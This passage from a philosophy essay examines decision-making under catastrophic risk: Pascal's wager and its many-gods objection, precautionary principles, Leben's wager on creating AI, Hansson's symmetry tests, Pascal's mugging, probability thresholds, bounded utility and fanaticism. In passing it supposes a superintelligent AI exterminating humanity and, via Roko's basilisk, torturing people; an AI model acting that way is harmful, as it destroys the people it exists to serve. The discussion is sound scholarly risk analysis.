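| | A god who favours Christians | A god who favours Muslims | A god who favours sceptics | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
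| Choose Christianity | ∞ | *f* | *f* | *f* |
| Choose Islam | *f* | ∞ | *f* | *f* |
| Choose neither | *f* | *f* | ∞ | *f* |

Without the sceptics' god, Christianity and Islam would both have infinite expected value, so the wager could not decide between them, but unbelief would still be the worst choice. Some of Pascal's defenders accept that result and say that the bettor should pick a religion and hope it is the right one. The sceptics' god undermines this defence because he saves unbelievers and annihilates everyone else. An unbeliever only has to allow that he might exist for unbelief to have infinite expected value too.

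Such gods are easy to invent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards those who don't. In 1966 James Cargile proposed a separate god for every real number, each of whom would rather contemplate that number than do anything else.

Pascal's defenders reply that some gods are more probable than others. Jeff Jordan would dismiss gods with no tradition behind them, while William Lycan and George Schlesinger prefer the simplest hypothesis, which they take to be an absolutely perfect being. Saka (2001) rejects both criteria in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*. Requiring a tradition would still leave several rivals. Saka later pointed out that Pascal's own contemporaries knew of Judaism, Islam, ancient paganism and several kinds of Protestantism.

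Duncan agrees with the defenders that probabilities must matter, and he gives an example to show why. An urn holds a million marbles, of which one is white. One lottery ticket wins if the marble drawn is black, and another wins if it is white. If the prize is infinite, both tickets have the same expected value, yet everyone would choose the first. He therefore replaces ∞ with a finite number *H*, as large as anyone likes. Christianity then has a higher expected value than unbelief when

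*p*(Christians' god) − *p*(sceptics' god) > *f* / *H*

where *f* now stands for the worldly goods at stake, each multiplied by its probability. Because *H* is so large, the right-hand side is almost zero, and the more probable god wins however small his lead. Merely pointing out that a sceptics' god is possible no longer defeats the wager.

Duncan still thinks that the wager fails, because nobody can tell which of these two gods is more probable. He considers the New Testament evidence for the Christians' god, but extremely weak evidence. He also finds it hard to believe that a morally perfect god would provide too little evidence for Christianity and then save only Christians. Saving only the people who respected the lack of evidence would also be unjust, he thinks, but less so. He puts the probability of either god at a small fraction of 1 per cent, and thinks the difference is too small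 for humans to judge. Readers who think the New Testament is stronger evidence will reject that estimate, but they can accept his general point that an opposite wager is a serious threat only when we cannot tell from the evidence which of the two wagers is better supported.

### When the precaution might be the catastrophe

Neil Manson used the many-gods objection in 2002 against the catastrophe principle. According to Turner and Hartzell, he found the same three parts in every precautionary principle: a kind of damage, a standard of knowledge about whether the activity would cause it, and a remedy. The catastrophe principle sets the standard of knowledge as low as possible, and Manson objected that, for all anyone knows, the remedy could also cause a catastrophe.

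Nuclear weapons, for example, might destroy civilisation, so the catastrophe principle requires governments to give them up. But the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that these weapons have kept the peace between large states since 1945. Leben cites this argument but calls it extremely contentious and does not defend it. Even if the argument is unproven, a vast conventional war after disarmament is at least possible, so the principle also forbids governments to give the weapons up.

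An advocate might add that a precaution must not itself carry a risk of catastrophe. But with such a low standard of knowledge, no precaution would meet this condition, so the principle would require nothing.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection in 2005 to what he called the strong precautionary principle. This principle, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires regulation "whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety, or the environment", even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Regulation carries such risks too, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating, which would paralyse anyone who tried to follow it. A version limited to catastrophes avoids Sunstein's objection, since most regulations don't threaten catastrophe, but Manson's objection still applies if a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough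 to require action.

The philosopher Steve Clarke applied the same reasoning in 2005 to proposals to halt research in AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. He argued that versions of the precautionary principle that seem strong enough to justify significant restrictions also lead to contradictory instructions, while weaker versions avoid the contradiction but do not seem to justify the restrictions.

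Defenders of precaution say Sunstein attacked a straw man. Alan Randall objected in 2011 that few people want a principle that applies to every risk, however small, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. The encyclopedia cites in his support a collection of case studies in which regulators ignored early warnings and serious damage followed. The collection is good evidence that the two risks can be very unequal, but weaker evidence of how often precaution is safer, because cases of ignored warnings tend to favour precaution.

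Randall's point about unequal risks supports a principle that requires a credible threat and compares it with the dangers of the precaution. It does not save the principle that Sunstein described, because a rule that any possible risk can trigger forbids both acts even if one is a thousand times more dangerous. Randall says that precautions should not raise the overall level of threat. Comparing the dangers avoids Clarke's dilemma, since it could justify a severe restriction whenever restricting was clearly less dangerous than not restricting. But someone has to decide what counts as credible. Turner and Hartzell warn that if the standard is too high, the principle will no longer apply to the uncertain threats for which people wanted it.

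### Leben's two extinctions

Leben makes an opposite wager about AI. He finds every premise of the argument against creating it "extremely credible", including the premise that the destruction of humanity would be an infinite loss. But he objects that people who use the argument consider only one way humanity might die out.

In what Leben calls catastrophe α, humanity creates a superintelligent AI, which then exterminates humanity. He takes the reasoning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Because so many different values are possible, a superpowerful AI's values will very probably conflict with human ones, and the easiest way for it to end the conflict would be to kill everyone.

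In catastrophe β, humanity goes extinct because it did not create general AI. Leben introduces the idea with Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question" (1956), in which people have colonised the observable universe largely thanks to AI, and the only remaining threat is the slow running-down of the universe. He says that whether humanity could survive the threats it faces without superintelligent AI is an empirical question, and that the probability is unknown. He puts his personal credence in β well above the threshold for taking a danger seriously, but gives no evidence for it.

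| | Extinction | No extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Create AI | −∞ (catastrophe α) | An end to poverty, disease, boredom and war |
| Do not create AI | −∞ (catastrophe β) | Life much as it is |

Leben argues that if both catastrophes are plausible, the two infinite losses cancel. Only the right-hand column then matters, and AI clearly has the better outcome there, so creating it is "always a better choice for humans".

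### Why the losses do not cancel

Both acts in Leben's table have an expected value of −∞. These values do not cancel, because infinity minus infinity is undefined, as it was for the two safety measures. The benefits of AI do not change this, because adding any finite benefit to −∞ still gives −∞. The table therefore gives no reason to create AI or to refrain from creating it.

Leben could try to save the conclusion with one of Hájek's repairs, which gives each outcome two scores and compares the finite scores only when the infinite scores are equal. For AI, the first comparison would be between the chances of extinction. The end of poverty and disease would then count only if α and β had exactly the same probability. Leben argues only that both probabilities are above a threshold, which they could be even if one were ten times the other.

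Finite losses can cancel only if their probabilities match. Suppose that extinction is a loss of 1,000 units and that AI would bring benefits worth 10 units if extinction does not occur. If the probability of α is 5 per cent, creating AI has an expected value of (0.05 × −1,000) + (0.95 × 10) = −40.5. If the probability of β is 1 per cent, not creating it has an expected value of 0.01 × −1,000 = −10. The table shows this case, its reverse, and a case with equal probabilities.

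| Chance of α if AI is created | Chance of β if it is not | Value of creating AI | Value of not creating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | −40.5 | −10 |
| 1% | 5% | −0.1 | −50 |
| 3% | 3% | −20.3 | −30 |

In the first case it is better not to create AI, and in the second it is much better to create it. Leben says the extinctions always cancel, so that the choice depends on the ordinary benefits, but this is true only in the third case.

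The ordinary benefits can decide the question even when the two probabilities differ, but the larger the loss, the smaller that difference can be. With β at 1 per cent, creating AI in this example is the better choice as long as α is below about 1.98 per cent. If extinction were a loss of 100,000 units, the limit would fall to about 1.01 per cent. Someone who thinks, as Leben does, that extinction is incomparably bad should therefore expect the benefits of AI to settle the question almost never.

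His table also leaves out delay. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between abstaining from a risky activity and making the harm less likely. Never creating AI is abstinence, whereas waiting twenty years for safety research is an attempt at prevention. Catastrophe β is extinction from never creating AI, so people who wait are exposed only to the threats that strike before the AI arrives. A twenty-year delay makes some difference to the danger from asteroids or pandemics, but none to the danger from the end of the universe.

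Suppose that AI created now has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity, that twenty years of research would reduce this to 4 per cent, and that other threats have a 0.01 per cent chance of doing so each year until a safe AI removes them. Over the next 1,000 years the chances of extinction would be:

| | From AI | From other threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create AI now | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Create it in 20 years | 4% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
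| Never create it | 0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

On these invented figures, β is a strong argument against giving up AI permanently but a weak one against waiting. If the research reduced the danger by only a tenth of a percentage point, however, people would be safer creating AI now. A full comparison would also include the benefits people lose while they wait.

### Evidence as a tie-breaker

Defenders of precaution usually answer opposite wagers by pointing to evidence. Rendall, for example, argued that the dangers of burning more fossil fuel and of burning less do not cancel. This reply is stronger for technological risks than for Pascal's wager. Duncan could say that his two gods were too close in probability to tell apart because he thought both extremely improbable. But if one person puts α at 5 per cent and β at 1 per cent, and another reverses the figures, the two probabilities differ by four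 percentage points either way, and people can look for evidence about the threats to humanity and about whether AI would help against them.

Evidence may also favour the opposite wager. If it turned out that some other danger would very probably kill everyone within a century and that only advanced AI could prevent it, the tie would break in favour of developing AI.

When nobody has evidence for either α or β, we do not know that they are equally probable, and one may be far more likely than the other. We therefore cannot assume that they cancel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that treating unknown probabilities as equal creates an illusion of control, since it replaces ignorance with a precise number. Hansson has called a similar way of thinking the "tuxedo fallacy". In such cases, we need some way of reasoning without probabilities.

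### Hansson's tests for mere possibilities

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) discusses nanotechnology, whose critics feared mind control and self-replicating machines and whose enthusiasts hoped for cheap solar energy and the revival of frozen corpses. Nobody could put meaningful probabilities on any of these outcomes. Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that relies only on what an act might lead to.

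Some arguments of this kind are good. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it could be loaded. He should obviously put it down, even though there is no reason to think it is loaded. But people can construct such arguments without limit. Almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and since almost any alternative could too, that possibility doesn't help a person choose between them.

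Hansson proposes two tests to distinguish the pistol case from the quarrel case. Each is a check for a symmetry that would make the argument useless, and both apply to hopes as well as fears.

**The test of alternative effects** applies when someone objects to an act because it could have a terrible result. One then checks whether the same act could just as plausibly have a good result that matters at least as much. For example, nanotechnology might produce brain implants for controlling people's behaviour, but it might also produce implants that let disabled people regain control of their limbs.

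**The test of alternative causes** is whether the same result, or something equally bad, would be just as plausible if nobody performed the act. Critics warned of a "nano divide" between those who have nanotechnology and those who do not. Hansson answers that any useful new technology could create such a divide, including whatever would receive the money if nanotechnology did not. He applies the same test to the hope that nanotechnology might make desalination cheap. Biotechnology might do so too, so until someone can outline a solution, the hope is a reason to support research in general.

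The pistol example passes both tests, because pulling the trigger offers no benefit comparable to the visitor's life and putting the pistol down creates no similar danger.

An argument that fails a test loses its force, but that failure alone does not support the opposite act. Hansson notes that if the good and bad effects are equally important, one can conclude only that the original objection does not work. He also restricts the tests to cases where nobody has information about which possibility is more likely. Once someone has such information, a matching possibility on the other side is no longer enough to defeat the argument.

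In 2011 he made the tests part of a longer procedure with five steps:

1. Search for possibilities that count in different directions.
2. Examine them scientifically, which may make some more specific and refute others.
3. Apply the two symmetry tests to those that remain.
4. Judge how serious the survivors are by whether they involve something new, whether their effects have any limit in space or time, and whether they interfere with complex systems.
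5. Imagine looking back on the decision from each possible future, and look for a course of action that would still be defensible.

The first step guards against considering only the possibilities that happen to have come up, or only those that suit one's own side. For AI, a search turns up α and β, but also stranger possibilities. The New Republic describes "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment from the online forum LessWrong in which an otherwise benevolent future AI tortures for eternity everyone who failed to help create it. This is Pascal's wager as an argument for building AI. The argument fails the test of alternative effects, because an AI that tortured the people who did create it is no less plausible.

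At the second step, people who claim that AI may destroy humanity have to argue for something more specific than that a new technology could be dangerous. Bostrom proposes a mechanism, in which AI systems acquire aims that conflict with those of their makers, and people can examine whether this happens. Those who claim that humanity may die out without AI would likewise have to identify a threat that could kill everyone, explain how AI would stop it, and show that nothing else would.

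The symmetry tests make that last requirement important. If AI might deflect an asteroid but a rocket might too, then that hope, like the hope of cheap desalination, supports technology in general rather than AI in particular. An advocate of AI could reasonably answer that AI would speed up every other kind of research, so no single rival could replace it. Whether that answer succeeds depends on how soon the threats will arrive and how much progress people would make without AI.

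The fear of AI has to pass the same tests. The test of alternative effects is whether an AI is as likely to save humanity as to destroy it. The test of alternative causes is whether extinction would be just as plausible if nobody built the AI, for instance through nuclear war. If either is true, or if nobody can tell, the possibility of α is no longer a reason against creating AI. Leben's conclusion then has some support, because the ordinary benefits of AI would still be a reason to create it. His argument is much better as an appeal to symmetry than as a sum with infinities, but it works only if β survives scientific scrutiny about as well as α does.

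If both survive, the fourth step counts somewhat against AI. Extinction is unlimited in space and time whatever its cause. But a machine more intelligent than people would be new, whereas humanity has survived every natural disaster in its history without one. This record is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, but much less so about nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which are recent and which an advocate of β is more likely to choose as threats.

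Leben left out the option of delaying AI for a fixed period of testing. If people chose this and the danger turned out to have been imaginary, they would have lost some years of AI's benefits, but they could defend the delay by citing what they did not know when they decided. It would be harder to defend having renounced AI for ever because of a possibility that nobody had investigated, if a plague then arrived that AI could have stopped. It would be equally hard to defend having skipped the tests if the AI proved lethal. A limited delay might also end badly, since the plague could come during it. How long a delay would be worth that risk depends on how much the testing would reduce the danger from AI, so choosing its length requires at least rough probabilities.

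## The view that very small probabilities should be ignored

If a person multiplies each loss by its probability, a large enough loss makes even a one-in-a-trillion threat urgent. Some philosophers conclude that she should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Their main example is Pascal's mugging, a version of the wager in which the payoff is enormous but finite.

### The mugger's offer

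The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer and made Pascal the victim. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal. He claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to give Pascal any finite number of extra happy days. Pascal's credence that the man has this power and will keep his word is 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 1 in 10¹⁶. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. In return for the wallet, the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸. The promise is therefore worth

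10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 100 happy days

and it costs one. Pascal thinks 2,000 happy days exactly twice as good as 1,000, so he can find no flaw in the sum and hands over the wallet. The objections to infinite value do not help him, because nothing here is infinite.

Pascal should arguably believe a larger promise less, but this defeats the mugger only if his credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows. He reasons this way earlier in the dialogue, when he puts the chance that the man will bring him 100 livres at perhaps 1 in 1,000, and the chance of 20,000 livres much lower. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) points out that the mugger does not object. Yudkowsky had already explained why credence might not fall as fast as the promise grows.

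He considers formal versions of Ockham's razor, which give a hypothesis a lower probability the longer the computer program needed to describe it. Each extra binary digit in the program halves the probability. A very short program, however, can describe a gigantic number. In a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27. The next step, 3↑↑↑3, is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, about 7.6 trillion levels high. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra arrow makes the mugger's promise a thousand times less credible:

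| Happy days promised | Pascal's credence | Expected happy days |
|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 = 27 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | practically 0 |
| 3↑↑3 = 7,625,597,484,987 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.0000076 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 1 in 10²¹ | too many to write out |

Pascal should refuse the first two offers. The third is worth more than anything else he could do with his money, and dividing its value by another trillion would make no noticeable difference.

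A second stranger might punish everyone who pays the first, which would be a reason not to pay. But with payoffs this large, the two threats would cancel only if their probabilities were almost exactly equal. Yudkowsky worried about an AI designed to calculate expected values, because it would act on the smallest difference between the probabilities, while a human would dismiss the threat. He had no solution, but wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars" to such a mugger.

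### Making credence fall with the payoff

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a solution in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. If the fate of a billion people depends on one person's choice, only one person in a billion holds that position, so anyone who thinks she is that person should start from a very low credence. Let her credence in being able to help *N* people be *c* / *N*, where *c* is a constant. The expected number of people helped is then (*c* / *N*) × *N* = *c*, so the mugger cannot raise it by promising to help more people. If *c* is below 1, his offer is worth less than one life.

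Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls this a "leverage penalty" and reports Yudkowsky's criticism that it may penalise hypotheses that are probable enough to take seriously. Suppose an astronomer calculates that an asteroid will kill all 8 billion people unless she raises the alarm. The penalty sets her starting credence at about 1 in 8 billion, but good telescope data could overcome that. If she then learns that humanity would otherwise have had 10 trillion descendants, the penalty becomes more than a thousand times greater. She would have to lower her estimate of the chance that the asteroid will hit or that her warning will matter, even though the number of descendants is not evidence about the asteroid's orbit. The penalty is reasonable for a stranger's unsupported claim, but much less reasonable for a danger people can measure.

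A mugger may not need to claim magical powers. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint, appealing to the minute chance that an everyday act will change the long-term future of humanity. Each of his claims is plausible, so the descendant cannot dismiss the argument by calling him a liar.

### The case for a threshold

If credence in a threat doesn't fall fast enough as the stakes rise, one can change the rule for acting on it. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces the idea of ignoring very small probabilities to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who wrote that one must neglect them and take them to be zero. Bradley Monton, who named this view "Nicolausian discounting", defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and would discount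 such probabilities to zero however much is at stake.

One of Monton's examples is the St Petersburg game, which offers a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. As with Weitzman's fat tail, the expected value has no limit, so someone who maximises it should pay any finite price to play. If she pays 1,000 units, she has a 511 in 512 chance of losing money. Monton concludes that people who follow the standard rule may, with high probability, needlessly end up "poor and on death's door".

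A common defence of the standard rule is that following it works best in the long run, because a gambler's average winnings approach the expected value if she plays often enough. Monton replies that people live only once, which is too short a time for very unlikely gambles to average out. Bostrom's Pascal would need to meet the mugger quadrillions of times before he could expect a single payment. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, finds this reply persuasive for choices about one's own life but less so for moral choices, because so many people make them that some of their unlikely gambles will succeed. His argument applies better to charitable donations than to human extinction, which can happen only once.

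Nicholas Smith offered a different argument in 2014. Everyone agrees that people may ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero. But no one can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any rule for human beings must tolerate a small error, and people may therefore also ignore outcomes whose probability is close enough to zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule needs a margin of error too. If people may ignore outcomes with probabilities below some small number ε, they may also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all outcomes. Smith seems to prefer a margin that varies between gambles and, when a gamble has finitely many possible outcomes, is smaller than the probability of the least likely one. That version helps with the St Petersburg game but not with the mugging, which has only two outcomes.

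Discounting very small probabilities may also achieve less than its supporters expect. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, discounting protects people from Pascal's mugging, but Kosonen denies that it refutes longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in our decisions.

Regulators similarly call a risk *de minimis* when they consider it too small to act on, and American agencies have often used a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as the threshold. This practice need not conflict with the break-even rule, because the harm is finite and fairly well understood, and removing the last fraction of a risk may cost more than it is worth. Monton's proposal is more radical, because he would ignore the probability even if the harm were a trillion times greater.

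### Where to draw the line and what to count

In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon set the threshold for ignoring a probability at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the day. Beckstead and Thomas use 1 in 100,000 as an illustration. Nobody has shown that either figure is right. The blog post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) looks for a principled way to set a threshold but acknowledges that its own approach is still somewhat arbitrary.

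Setting the threshold even slightly wrong can matter a great deal, because small changes in probability near it have enormous effects. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles. One could create 10⁸⁰ good lives, but its probability is a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold. The other could create a single life, with a probability just above the threshold. On the threshold view, the first gamble is no better than the second. The view also still requires people to take some long shots. If the threshold is 0.00001 and there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, a person must give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of something sufficiently better.

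The threshold view also needs a way of counting risks. Suppose that there are a thousand independent ways in which a technology could destroy humanity, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 ignores every one of them. But the chance that at least one will happen is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009995

or about one in a thousand, which is a hundred times her threshold. Whether she takes the danger seriously depends on whether an engineer gives her one figure or a list, and the more thorough the list, the safer the technology will seem.

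Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version, which they call tail discounting. A person arranges the outcomes from worst to best and discounts a bad outcome only if the probability of *something at least that bad* is below the threshold, rather than judging each outcome by its own probability. She treats very good outcomes in the same way. All thousand failures end in extinction, so she counts them together and gets a probability of one in a thousand. She also uses the discounted outcomes to break ties. This answers an objection Barrington (2022) raises in *Deontological decision theory*, that a person who excludes improbable states altogether will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. With the tie-breaker, she will choose the smaller risk if it costs her nothing, though she still won't pay a penny for it.

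Grouping the outcomes does not help when the risks come in separate decisions, because repeated risks accumulate, as Taleb and colleagues stressed. A government might consider a series of experiments, each with a trivial benefit and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If it ignores very small probabilities, it will approve each experiment, and after a million of them the chance of human extinction is 63 per cent. This example is a good reason to accept the thesis of Yoaav Isaacs's 2016 article "Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected", which Wilkinson lists among the compelling replies to arguments for ignoring small probabilities.

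The government could sensibly assess the whole programme here instead of each experiment, but someone then has to decide how much of history counts as one programme. Over 100,000 years, an annual risk of one in a billion adds up to Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. The cancer benchmark raises the same difficulty, except that the risks add up across people instead of years. If 300 million people each face a one-in-a-million risk, about 300 of them will develop cancer.

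### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of refusing long shots has serious drawbacks, and so does accepting them. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. If she accepts, he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999². Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

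| Exchanges made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each exchange looks like an excellent bargain, since it would be strange to refuse ten times as much life to avoid so small a loss of probability. But after 50,000 exchanges the ticket is practically worthless, and she dies that night. There are only three ways out:

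- **Recklessness.** She accepts that the last ticket is better than the first. A reckless person will give up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large gain. This is nearly the same as what Wilkinson calls fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** She refuses one of the exchanges. At some point, then, no increase in the prize, however vast, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
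- **Intransitivity.** She holds that every ticket is better than the one before but denies that the last is better than the first. This breaks the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The paradox does not depend on these particular numbers. If a larger prize can always outweigh a slight fall in probability, one can build a chain of improvements from certainty down to any probability above zero. Beckstead and Thomas set intransitivity aside, although they think their argument might reasonably make someone more sympathetic to it. The best-known drawback of intransitive preferences is that a person who has them could pay a little for every exchange, pay again to swap the last ticket for the first, and then start over.

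The same chain of reasoning applies to losses. It starts with one certain death, and each step multiplies the number of deaths by ten while slightly lowering the probability. If every step makes the prospect worse, a minute chance of a vast number of deaths is worse than one certain death. A reckless person should therefore sacrifice a life to eliminate that chance. A timid person must say that at some step, a slightly smaller chance of ten times as many deaths is no worse.

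### Bounded utility

One way to be timid is to put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Suppose that the utility of saving *n* lives is

*n* / (*n* + 1 billion)

Saving one life is then worth about one billionth, saving 8 billion is worth 0.89, and no number of lives is worth more than 1. However many people the mugger promises to save, his offer is worth at most 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ to someone with Pascal's credence. If the money he asks for would otherwise save a life, refusing is worth ten million times as much, so it is rational to refuse even without a threshold below which probabilities are ignored.

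The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows people to be cautious by giving extra weight to bad outcomes, which reduces the influence of a small chance of a large prize. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that if utility has no upper limit, a big enough prize can still make up for the reduced weight.

A limit on value causes problems even in choices where no probability is small. Under the formula above, a 50 per cent chance of saving 8 billion people is better than a 44 per cent chance of saving any number, even trillions. Beckstead and Thomas give an example of two gambles on a fair coin. The first offers 10 billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second offers 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is already close to the limit, the extra second of misery can make the second gamble worse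 than the first.

A limit on how bad things can be seems even harder to accept, since the last death in a catastrophe is surely as bad as the first. If we apply the same formula to deaths, with a minus sign, a certain loss of 100 million people has a utility of −0.091, while a 10 per cent chance of losing all 8 billion has a utility of −0.089. Someone with these values would choose the chance of extinction, although it kills eight times as many people on average. Beckstead and Thomas regard this kind of risk-seeking as an especially implausible consequence of timidity.

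If value has an upper limit, how much good an action does also depends on things nobody can change. If there are wonderful civilisations in distant galaxies, the total value in the world may already be near the limit, and relieving extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing. A defender might apply the limit only to goods such as extra years of one person's life, where later years plausibly matter less. That seems reasonable, but the limit would then give no reason to refuse to pay a mugger who promises to save other people.

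### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts the reckless answer. He imagines a donor choosing between two charities for a gift of $2,000. One would certainly save a life by distributing mosquito nets. The other has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible, through research on how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. He thinks the donor should support the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and even if the number of lives is finite, provided it is large enough.

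Wilkinson knows that most people find this absurd, but he doubts that their intuitions about low probabilities are reliable. In one study, jurors convicted as readily on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings show that people handle small probabilities badly, but not that they are wrong about the positronium, so he also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse absurdities.

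One of his arguments is about scale. Suppose someone thinks that no prize at odds of one in a million is better than certainly saving 10,000 lives. She may still think that a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 million lives is better than certainly saving one. But if we multiply both prizes by 10,000, she must compare a one-in-a-million chance of saving 100 billion people with certainly saving 10,000, and her ranking reverses although the structure of the choice is the same. Alternatively, she may think that no prize at those odds is better than even a trivial benefit that is certain. Then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

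Bounded utility leads to the first answer, which people who believe utility is bounded can accept, because it follows directly from the bound. A probability threshold leads to the second, which is hard to defend.

Wilkinson's stranger argument depends on uncertainty about ancient history. He assumes that the value of an outcome is the total value of everything that ever happens, including lives in ancient Egypt, and that nobody knows exactly how good those lives were. Someone who rejects fanaticism may prefer saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a vast number. But if her uncertainty about Egypt is wide enough and has the right shape, adding it to both options makes the long shot *more* likely than the certain life to bring the world's total above any given level. One more life rarely makes the difference to whether the total reaches a given level, whereas the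 long shot, if it succeeds, brings the total above almost any level. A very weak principle, which even opponents of expected value usually accept, then requires her to choose the long shot.

For one life and odds of one in a billion, the result holds for a suitable distribution about a billion lives wide. Her choice must therefore depend on how uncertain she is about events she cannot affect.

The problem gets worse if the uncertainty concerns the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists still have much to discover. She could spend years digging until she knew exactly how good life there had been. If she thinks a known past makes no difference to the choice, she can be sure that she would no longer consider the long shot better, whatever she found. Yet until she digs, she must consider it better. Wilkinson thinks this is irrational, and that fanaticism is easier to accept. A critic could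 reply that she should count only what her own act changes, which would exclude Egypt and the Indus Valley. Beckstead and Thomas mention this reply but cite objections to it.

Beckstead and Thomas argue against recklessness on the grounds that it leads back to Pascal's wager. A reckless person would give up any sure finite good for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some sufficiently large finite prize. An infinite prize at the same odds is at least as good, so she must prefer that to the sure good too. The same argument works for any probability above zero, so her preferences about finite prizes alone commit her to giving up any finite good for the smallest chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything on searching for infinite value, because they are never completely certain that the search is hopeless.

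People who are unsure whether to be reckless may end up reckless anyway. If they weigh moral theories by expected utility, as some philosophers recommend, even a small credence in a theory that sets no upper limit on value makes their overall preferences reckless. They could avoid this by following only the theory they find most probable, but they would then ignore every other theory, including one they thought almost as likely.

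### From one in ten to one in a billion

The dispute affects fewer real decisions than these examples suggest. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, not counting future generations. The last column uses the bounded formula to give the number of certain deaths that would be equally bad.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 | With bounded utility |
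|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | counts | 98 million |
| 1% | 80 million | counts | 9 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million | counts | 890,000 |
| One in a billion | 8 | ignored | about 1 |

In the first three rows, the catastrophe is serious under every approach. Bounded utility greatly reduces how much a society should pay to prevent it, but the loss still amounts to hundreds of thousands of lives or more. Buffon's threshold is high compared with the others, but it is only 0.01 per cent. A threshold high enough to ignore a 0.1 per cent risk would also imply that Rendall's homeowner should not insure her house, since her chance of a fire was below 0.05 per cent. Wilkinson calls it "clearly foolish" to ignore a probability as high as 1 per cent.

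At a probability of one in a billion, the theories disagree in principle, but much depends on whose lives are counted. If only people now alive count, the expected loss is eight lives, which might justify only a cheap precaution. If 10 trillion future people also count, the expected loss rises to about 10,000 lives, and with larger estimates of the future population it could exceed every present concern. A fanatic has to act on the expected loss, however large it becomes. Someone who disregards probabilities below a threshold ignores the threat, and someone with the bounded utility function described above never treats it as worse than one certain death.

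People often use the phrase "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* calls this a "bastardized version" of the problem. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is too large to count as Pascal's mugging, though it may be a bad estimate. Critics who dismiss a warning about AI as Pascal's mugging are assuming that the probability is minute, which only evidence about AI could show.

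The threshold can still matter for a large risk when each precaution reduces it only slightly. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent and that a small research grant would lower it by one in a billion. Under tail discounting the grant counts in full, because the probability of catastrophe is well above the threshold. But someone who applies the threshold to the difference that her own grant makes will give nothing. If ten million donors could each make the same reduction and all reasoned this way, the risk would stay at 1 per cent, although together they could have eliminated it.

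## The view that ordinary cost–benefit sums are enough

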